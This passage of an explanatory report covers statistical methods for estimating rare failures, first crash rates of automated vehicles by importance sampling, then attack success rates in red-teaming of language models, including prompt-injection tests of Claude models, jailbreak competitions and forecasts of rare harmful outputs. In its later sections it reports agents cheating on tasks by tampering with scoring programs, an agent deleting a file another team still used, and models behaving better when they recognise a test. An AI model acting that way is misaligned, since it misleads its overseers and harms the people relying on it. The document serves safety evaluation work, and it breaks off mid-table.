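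The method can also give a badly wrong estimate when the car has a weakness the tester doesn't know about. Suppose the car also hits pedestrians who step out from behind a van, which happens on one trip in a million, so the true crash rate is now two in a million. The tester has left pedestrians at their natural frequency, so there is a 90% chance that none steps out during the 100,000 trips. The estimate is then about one crash per million trips, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which excludes the true rate. If one pedestrian does step out, that crash has a weight of about 1 and the estimate jumps to 11 per million. The method is unbiased, because its average over many repetitions is two per million, but almost every individual estimate is far from the true rate.

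*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves more generally that if the sampling distribution misses an important region of failures, the estimate is systematically too low and the measured error will probably still look small. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. Running more simulations is not a dependable check, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number until one of the missed crashes is sampled.

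### Dense reinforcement learning in 2023

A real trip involves thousands of decisions by other drivers, and its weight is the product of P/q over all of them. If the simulator alters many decisions, the weights vary enormously and a few trips dominate the estimate. Earlier tests therefore covered only a few seconds and a few vehicles, as *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) explains. The Michigan researchers solved this by altering only selected vehicles at critical moments and letting everyone else drive naturally, so most of the ratios equal 1.

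In 2021 they chose those moments with hand-written rules. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to do it. The network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good results, normally uses every moment of every simulated drive. Feng and colleagues kept only the critical moments, discarding more than 99% of the time steps, and called this dense reinforcement learning. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, the dense version succeeded while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

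The basic experiment used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drives simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million drives, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Drives needed for a 30% margin of error | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic made crashes 20,000 times more frequent but cut the number of drives needed by a factor of only about 2,100, because many of its crashes had little weight in the estimate. Reaching a 30% margin at 90% confidence took almost 300 crashes, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

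The weighted crash rate agreed with the natural one. However, 234 million natural drives at that rate contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily have missed a 25% error.

Feng and colleagues also got a misleading result in one experiment when they gathered training data with the same network they were training. Crashes became much more frequent, which looked like success, but the weighted estimate was too low. They fixed this by gathering the data with a separate, unchanging policy.

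Their largest speed-up came from testing a real car on tracks with virtual traffic around it. The car ran Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The crash estimate reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 at Mcity, the university's urban test site, compared with 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic. The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster is based on these results. But so few tests could miss a weakness. A type of crash with a 1% chance of occurring in each test would have a 31% chance of never appearing in 117 tests.

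### The behavioural safety assessment of 2026

In October 2026 the group combined this method with a test closer to a driving exam. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-part assessment for independent testers who can't inspect the car's software. The Behavioral Competency Test runs the car through a catalogue of chosen scenarios. The Driving Intelligence Test drives it through simulated traffic and estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. The companion paper, *Part II*, applies both tests to a recent version of Autoware.

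The catalogue has 14 scenarios, covering crash types that account for 63.3% of reported crashes in the local county. Each scenario has 33 to 99 cases of low, medium or high risk. When another car cuts in, the risk depends on how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake. The testers skip trivial cases and those where a collision is unavoidable, run each of the others three times, and fail the car on the whole scenario if it collides even once. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

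| Scenario | Runs | Collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in ahead | 108 | 0 | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 150 | 0 | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 273 | 7 | Fail |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 222 | 102 | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 153 | 109 | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78 | Fail |

A pass rate over scenarios gives the seven collisions on left turns the same weight as the 78 with pedestrians. The result also depends on whether scenarios or runs are counted. Autoware passed 43% of the scenarios but avoided a collision in 78% of the runs. Neither figure accounts for how often each scenario occurs in real driving, and the runs include extra high-risk cases, so neither predicts how often the car would crash on the road.

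Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the 36 cut-in cases were independent random draws, passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below about 8%. The assessment's claim of 95% confidence depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. A fault in Autoware casts doubt on that assumption. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck while replanning its route around a merging vehicle, but only when the two were in a particular position relative to each other. A catalogue could easily include similar positions on either side of that one and miss the fault. The testers found it in the simulated traffic, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

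In the simulated traffic, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, or once every 332 miles. The human rate was 3 per million miles, about a thousand times lower. For this car, this part of the assessment mostly measured typical performance, although Liu, Wang and colleagues present it as a way to find long-tail risks. Situations that arise once in a million miles can't cause a crash every 332 miles. Many of the crashes happened when another driver pushed into a roundabout and Autoware, which had the right of way, didn't slow down until the other car was in its path. If Autoware also had a set of very rare weaknesses that together caused crashes at the human rate, they would add only 0.1% to the total, too little to notice.

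With a much safer car, rare scenarios would dominate the estimate, and the choice of sampling distribution would matter more. The simulator identifies dangerous moments by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash in them. If a situation is harmless to humans but confuses the automated car, the simulator doesn't make it more frequent, so the estimate would probably miss that weakness.

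The researchers also used the catalogue to test a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, with a dummy car and a dummy child on a test track. The Tesla passed all ten cases from two scenarios. They call this a demonstration, which is appropriate because ten independent passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

### Three scores for one car

A third approach ignores how often situations occur. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, describe a scenario by its starting positions and speeds and by what the other vehicles do at each step. They draw combinations at random within fixed limits and measure the share that are dangerous, such as those where the time to collision falls to one second or less. They call this measure volume-based because it gives the dangerous proportion of the space of possible scenarios.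 A crash rate instead weights each scenario by its probability.

The method needs no data on real traffic and largely avoids the curse of rarity. Of the five-second car-following scenarios, 17% were dangerous, and the calculation took 47 seconds on an ordinary computer. That percentage means little on its own, because it includes dangers that no car could avoid and depends on how long the scenarios last. For the same simulated controller, it was under 4% when scenarios lasted a fifth of a second.

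Zhou and colleagues argue that the volume measure and the crash rate will rank two very safe cars approximately the same way, because such cars differ only in a few unlikely scenarios, so weighting by probability hardly matters. This doesn't follow, because unlikely scenarios can differ greatly in probability. A one-in-a-million danger causes a thousand times as many crashes as a one-in-a-billion danger, even if both take up the same amount of scenario space.

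Zhou and colleagues' ranking of six production cars shows another difference between volume and crash rate. They modeled each car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The safest car by volume had the shortest target gap, about half a second, and they attribute this result to its strong response to differences in speed. But every scenario starts from a random gap, so the volume measure doesn't penalize a car for a short target gap. A crash rate would, because the car would spend more of its time close to the vehicle ahead.

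The invented car below has four scenarios, and all variants of each scenario are equally likely.

| Scenario | Share of scenario space | Encounters per million miles | Encounters that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 50% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Car pulls out at a junction | 30% | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Car on the wrong side of the road | 19% | 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 |
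| Traffic lights out of order | 1% | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

Suppose a thorough catalogue test marks a scenario as failed if the car ever crashes in it. Each of three possible upgrades improves a different score and leaves the other two scores almost unchanged.

| Upgrade | Scenarios passed | Crashes per million miles | Scenario space that ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 14.1 | 18% |
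| Halve crashes when the car ahead brakes | 0 of 4 | 9.1 | 18% |
| Halve crashes with cars on the wrong side | 0 of 4 | 14.1 | 11% |
| Prevent all crashes at broken traffic lights | 1 of 4 | 14.1 | 18% |

Of the three measures, the crash rate is the best for estimating how many crashes people will have, but it barely changes when either of the rarest scenarios becomes safer. The volume measure changes a lot, but it would also do so for a danger that no driver will ever meet. None of the three accounts for severity.

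If an evaluator publishes each scenario's exposure and crash probability separately, as in the first of these tables, readers can calculate the crash rate and see which scenarios improved. Importance sampling suits this well because it produces many crashes in the rare scenarios and records how much each crash should count.

### Whether the simulated crashes are realistic

Every weight in importance sampling contains P(x), the probability of an event in real traffic, which testers have to estimate. Suppose drivers in the red-light example actually run the light in front of the car on three trips in a million. The true crash rate is then three times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

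Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to get these probabilities right by making each simulated human driver occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle. They adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crash types resembled real records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's data. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test, since the researchers tuned the simulator to crash statistics. The close total also doesn't prove that the rarest kinds of mistake occur at the right frequency.

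A comparison with the 2023 study suggests that the results may be sensitive to the study's setup. By the 30-crash calculation above, the 21 million natural tests needed at Mcity imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. In 2026, Autoware crashed once every 332 miles in a simulation of the same site. The studies used different versions of the software and different models of the other drivers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is far too large to be sampling error.

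Both Autoware tests in 2026, one in simulation and one with a real car in virtual traffic, also bypassed perception by giving the software the true position of every object. The software therefore couldn't fail to notice a pedestrian or misclassify a crash, as Cruise's software did. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the two main gaps between their simulation and the road are in the realism of simulated sensors and of simulated human behaviour.

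Another objection, from Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, is that many crash generators make the other vehicle behave like an attacker rather than an ordinary driver. In crashes from two earlier generators, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating towards the test car, whereas real drivers usually notice the danger and brake. A car could do badly in these simulations without being unsafe in traffic.

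Their own simulator, CrashSim, starts from recordings of ordinary urban driving. An AI model that interprets images and text picks out a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash from a library of reconstructions and uses its timing and movements to guide the simulated vehicles. Emergency reactions such as braking took up 32% of the sequence leading to the collision in the real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's, and 12% when CrashSim ran without the retrieved crashes, so the library closed half of the gap. The mix of crash types was fairly close to national statistics. Moving about 9% of the simulated crashes to other categories would make the two match, compared with 28% when CrashSim ran without the AI model.

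Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near misses, then tested five planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The planners' normalized scores spanned a range of only 0.08 on ordinary driving but 0.58 on the new set. Planners that score almost the same in typical conditions can therefore perform very differently in dangerous ones. But the experiment doesn't show how many crashes any of the planners would have on the road, because the set deliberately contains far more danger than real traffic and its scenarios aren't weighted to correct for that.

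Like Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, CrashSim's library records how human drivers fail, so it offers little guidance on failures specific to automated cars.

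## Attack success rates for language models

Developers of language models, like testers of automated cars, expose their systems to far more danger than ordinary use does. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model do something its developer forbids, such as helping with a weapon. Sometimes they only want examples of what can go wrong. When they want a number, they usually report the attack success rate, which developers often cite as evidence that a new model is safer than the last.

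### How evaluators build the rate

An evaluator first chooses the targets, which are the forbidden results an attacker tries to get, and how many times to attempt each one. A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, marks each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. The evaluator then needs a rule for combining these marks into a single figure.

The same results can give a low or a high success rate, depending on how successes are counted. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The competition covered 22 models and 44 forbidden behaviours, so each combination of model and behaviour received about 1,900 attempts on average. The Decoder reports that every agent failed at least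 once, which makes the success rate 100% when counted by model.

Despite the name, most published rates are fractions of targets and not of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out. A common rule treats a target as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds against a given target. If attempts at the same target are independent, the expected success rate after k attempts is

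S(k) = average over all targets of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one attempt, this is just the average of p.

### What the first attempt hides

Suppose one model always fails on 1% of targets and never on the others, while a second model fails 1% of the time on every target. With one attempt per target, both have an expected attack success rate of 1%. With 100 independent attempts per target, counting a target as a success if any attempt works, the first model's rate is still 1%, but the second's rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The second model's rate rises because its failures are rare outputs that can occur on any target, whereas the first model's failures are confined to rare scenarios in which it always fails.

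An upgrade can therefore look much more effective after one attempt than after repeated attempts. Suppose 20% of a model's targets are weak, so an attempt on one succeeds half the time, and attempts on the rest never succeed. Upgrade X cuts the success rate on every weak target from 50% to 5% per attempt. Upgrade Y makes 90% of the weak targets unbreakable and leaves the other 10% unchanged.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
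|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Upgrade X | 1% | 8% | 19.9% |
| Upgrade Y | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Both upgrades cut the first-attempt rate by 90%, but X barely helps against someone who can try 100 times. X still makes attackers easier to notice and block, because they need 20 tries on average instead of two. How much this helps depends on how many attempts the developer's other defences allow.

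Some developers publish success rates for several numbers of attempts in system cards, the documents that describe how a developer tested a model before release. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models include tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the model reads to take control of the model. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from a February 2026 card, as reported by VentureBeat, and apply to a model operating a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards. The last column shows what would happen if every target were equally weak and all attempts were independent.

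| Model | Attempts | Reported rate | Rate if all targets were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |

The targets clearly weren't equally weak. A simple mixture fits all three Opus 4.5 figures. If 63% of the targets failed on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37% never did, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. That doesn't prove that the 37% are safe. If each of them failed once in 10,000 attempts, the rate after 100 attempts would rise by less than half a percentage point, which the test could hardly detect. Estimating failures that rare therefore requires a forecast.

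The Opus 4.6 system card reports that extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 targets. If it did, the 95% confidence interval around the 57.1% runs from 29% to 82%. The card also reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Averaging the two settings would have hidden how weak the model was in the first.

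The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a later result from a Gray Swan test, but only for 15 attempts. The attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, a clear improvement against an attacker with 15 tries. The first-attempt rate could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 2.0% for Opus 5. These ranges overlap, so the first-attempt rate might have risen. Anthropic's summary in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test the company reports.

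Evaluators can also measure the cost of a successful attack, which avoids fixing the number of attempts in advance. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Of four leading models, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol within their budget. A cost is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage, but like a percentage, it can hide differences between targets.

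### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and her co-authors treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two rates support a conclusion about safety if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the test measures those probabilities accurately, which they call measurement validity. In medicine, comparing the share of patients alive two years after one treatment with the share alive three years after another would not show which treatment works better, however many patients took part. They find that red-teaming studies often make similarly invalid comparisons.

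Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. For their own method, they drew 392 replies per target, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. For the rival, they drew only one reply per target. If an attack succeeds on just 1% of replies, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. By the formula above, an average success rate of about 0.6% per reply could produce a rate of 89%. The new method may still be better, but this comparison can't establish that. A fairer comparison would also draw 392 replies per target for the rival.

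Chouldechova and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20%, except at the settings that made replies most random, but the rate after 49 replies rose steadily with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one. Small chances add up over 49 replies, so rare outputs became much more important even where the average barely changed.

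They also took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one, unmodified, 50 times to a version of Llama 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was harmful. In the original comparison, the best attack method scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new method should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

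Attack success rates can also mislead when some of the requests are harmless. Several of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Answering the acceptable requests raises a model's attack success rate without harming anyone. If the next version refuses them, its rate falls without any improvement in safety.

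Errors by the judge can also create differences between equally safe models. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

where t is the share of real successes the judge recognizes and f is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The reported rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if t and f are 76% and 16% for the first model but 90% and 30% for the second. Something similar has occurred in practice: Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models.

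False alarms distort attack success rates most when successful attacks are rare. If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a true success rate of 0.1% is reported as 1.09%, and 92% of the reported successes are false alarms. An upgrade that halves the true rate would lower the reported rate only to 1.04%. Repeated attempts make the distortion worse. If the judge's errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to have an attack success rate of 63% after 100 attempts.

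Missed failures lower the reported rate instead. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to detect cheating in its tests of AI agents. Its researchers adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms and describe the resulting rates as lower bounds, because it may have missed some cheating. That description holds only if few false alarms remain. To correct a reported rate in either direction, people need to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model tested.

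### What a test with no failures proves

Even with a perfect judge and well-chosen targets, a test may find no failures. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead examines how far such a result should change someone's mind. Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which any one result could shift the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget.

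The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and produces harm on a fraction p₁ of prompts, or it is acceptable and does so on a smaller fraction p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by its probability from the acceptable one. For n independent prompts it is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ. A ratio near 1 means the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the test.

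Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, as many as AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The acceptable model's harm rate is half the unsafe model's. The middle column of the table assumes the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| Harm rates compared | Λ with no failures | Probability that the model is unsafe, after no failures | Λ with one failure |
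|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1.54 |

At the higher rates, finding no harmful replies cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 14. At the lower rates, it barely changes them. The top right entry shows that, at the higher rates, finding one harmful reply also makes the model look safer. This is because an unsafe model would be expected to produce about five harmful replies in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, so a single harmful reply fits the acceptable model better. At the lower rates, even an unsafe model would produce about half a harmful reply on average, so a single one is evidence against the model.

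The numbers depend on which two harm rates the evaluator compares. In the top row, even the acceptable model would produce a clean result only 7% of the time, so the true rate may well be lower than both. The weak result in the bottom row depends less on this choice. The comparison most favourable to the test is between a 0.1% harm rate and a model that never fails. Even then, Λ is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59, so 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of the 0.1% rate by less than half.

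Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen level τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

Cutting the odds by a factor of ten (τ = 0.1) takes 458 prompts when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 4,602 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%. Each further tenfold drop in the rates requires about ten times as many prompts. Kaur derives τ from the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, τ should be 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts at the higher pair of rates and 9,204 at the lower pair.

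Showing that an upgrade made a model safer takes even more prompts, because the evaluator has to compare two uncertain rates. Kaur calculates that each version needs 3,679 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. The same formula gives about 37,000 per version for a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. So a benchmark of ordinary size can give good evidence that a common kind of harm has become uncommon, but it will usually miss it when a rare kind becomes half as common.

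### Attacks that carry no evidence

A test doesn't need thousands of prompts if its attacks succeed much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Kaur extends the formula to any red-teaming procedure by replacing p₁ and p₀ with the procedure's chances of success against an unsafe and an acceptable model. Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at the lower harm rates in the table.

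If the team would instead succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure gives a Λ of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which is weak evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of both, Λ is 1 and the failure is no evidence about which kind of model the team faced. The attack success rate against unsafe models is the same in all three cases. Kaur describes a gap of two orders of magnitude between strong and weak procedures in a similar set of examples, but the figures there don't support that. On the logarithmic scale Kaur uses, one campaign by the first team provides about 5.4 times as much evidence as one by the second.

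An evaluator can estimate an attack's success rate on unsafe models by running it on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The success rate on acceptable models is harder to measure because it requires a model everyone agrees is acceptable. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it would also make the attack look more informative than it is.

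The Decoder's article on Opus 5 reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.3%. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.52, so an evaluator who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a 34% chance. The result would be more persuasive if the same attacks often succeeded against other models, and less so if they rarely succeeded against any.

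### Whether attempts are independent

All these formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families that share a template, so their results tend to agree. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Using 153 in Kaur's formula raises Λ at the higher harm rates from 0.073 to 0.46.

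Kaur warns that this substitution is only approximate, and here it overcorrects. A beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, puts Λ at about 0.28. A clean result then cuts the odds by a factor of 3.6, compared with 14 if the prompts were independent. Under that model, a system that fails on 1% of prompts would produce a clean result about 8% of the time instead of 0.5%. So even a modest correlation makes a clean result much weaker evidence. Few evaluators report how strong the correlation is.

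Repeated replies to one prompt are usually related as well. In Anthropic's test of Claude 2, which Kaur examines, the model answered each of 328 prompts five times, and four prompts (1.2%) produced a response that counted as harmful. If each of those four produced between one and five harmful replies and the others produced none, between 0.2% and 1.2% of all replies were harmful. The model card reports that one of the four produced harmful replies in about half of its samples, far more often than the overall rate.

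Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of safety results launched in December 2026, covers a competition held in November 2026. About 2.8% of the 5.7 million messages succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Many of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably matters as well. Kaur advises counting a whole campaign as one trial when the attacker learns from each reply.

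### One percentage from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker also shows how much an average over scenarios can conceal. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. Nobody attacks the agent, but the result is again a single percentage, the mean of the cheating rates in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

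If a model cheated every time in some scenarios and never in the others, multiplying its average by 25 would give the number of scenarios in which it cheated.

| Model | Average cheating rate | Equivalent number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |

Astra's average cheating rate is so low that it can't have cheated in more than about 20% of the runs of any scenario. Opus 5.5's average could mean that it cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, or that it cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. The second case would be much worse for a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

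Scenario rates for both versions of a model would also let readers calculate how much each scenario contributed to an improvement. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the average cheating rate fell by ten percentage points, or 71%. The newer model might cheat 71% less in every scenario, or it might have stopped cheating in two or three and stayed the same in the rest. It could even have become worse in some.

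To turn that into a tail share, the reader would also need to know how often each scenario arises in real use and how much harm it does. The average gives all 25 scenarios the same weight. In one that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which could harm a company more than an inflated test score would. Equal weights are reasonable for a public ranking because real frequencies differ between customers, but they mean that the percentage doesn't estimate how often an agent will cheat at work.

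The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse report only the chance that a single attempt breaks them, which for Astra is 1.4% on chemical weapons. If the safeguards always broke on a few targets and never on the rest, the rate after 100 attempts would still be 1.4%. If they were equally likely to break on every target and the attempts were independent, it would be 76%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so 1.4% is probably too low an estimate for repeated attempts.

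Gray Swan publishes the cheating data for each model and environment, so readers can already do part of the breakdown, but chance variation limits what they can learn from it. The interval for Opus 5.5's overall average runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and results for single scenarios are much less certain. If an agent cheats in none of five runs of a scenario, its true cheating rate there could still be as high as 45%. The breakdown can identify scenarios where an agent cheats often, but it would take many more runs to show that any single scenario is safe.

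## Estimating rare harmful outputs from small tests

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions. A harmful reply that never appears in the test can therefore still occur every day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures from the test results.

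Researchers can measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers the query once. A single reply only shows whether the model failed that time. The elicitation probability distinguishes a query on which the model fails once in a thousand replies from one on which it fails once in a billion, even if it has not yet failed on either.

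Measuring such small probabilities by repeatedly asking the model would take far too many replies. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this by choosing one specific harmful sentence in advance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence, however small. This leaves out the many other wordings in which the model could reveal the same information.

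### From one query to a whole deployment

Let pᵢ be the elicitation probability of query i. Jones and colleagues use three measures of the risk from n queries. The table applies them to two invented deployments of 10,000 queries each.

| Measure | Definition | One query at 50%, the rest at zero | Every query at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest pᵢ | 50% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries with pᵢ above a threshold, here 10% | 0.01% | 0% |
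| Aggregate risk | 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once | 50% | 63% |

Π means "multiply over all queries". The danger in the first deployment is a rare scenario, while in the second it is a rare output that any query can produce. The second deployment has the higher aggregate risk, although none of its queries looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query regularly produced the harmful sentence.

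### The Gumbel-tail forecast

All three measures depend heavily on the riskiest queries, and a small test contains few of those. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate, using the extreme value theory that traffic researchers apply to near misses. They first convert each elicitation probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. If the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the case in which the tail index is zero, then ln S falls along a straight line at high scores:

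ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−ln n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate Q for a much larger n, and convert the result back with p = exp(−exp(−Q)). Substituting Q into that last formula gives

−ln p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

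Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. At these two thresholds −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so it falls by a factor of 1.5 when queries become ten times rarer. If it falls by the same factor in each of the next two tenfold steps, it reaches 9.2/1.5² = 4.1, which gives a probability of e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%. The forecast is then that one query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour at least 1.7% of the time.

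If the same line describes every query, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. Testing 1,000 queries once each would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, and testing 100,000 would have a 12% chance of finding at least one. The riskiest 0.1% of queries would produce about 92% of the expected failures.

The forecast is sensitive to the assumption of a straight line. With a tail index of −0.2 instead of zero, the same two measurements would give 0.2% for the one-in-100,000 query, and with +0.2 they would give 17%. Even if the relationship is a straight line, ten points determine its slope only to within about a third, so the forecast could range from roughly 0.5% to 4%. Jones and colleagues justify the zero index partly by analogy with how models improve during training, which is suggestive but not proof.

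### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each, a model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the small sets to forecast the worst query in the large ones. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −ln p as log-normal.

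| Forecast of worst-query risk | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
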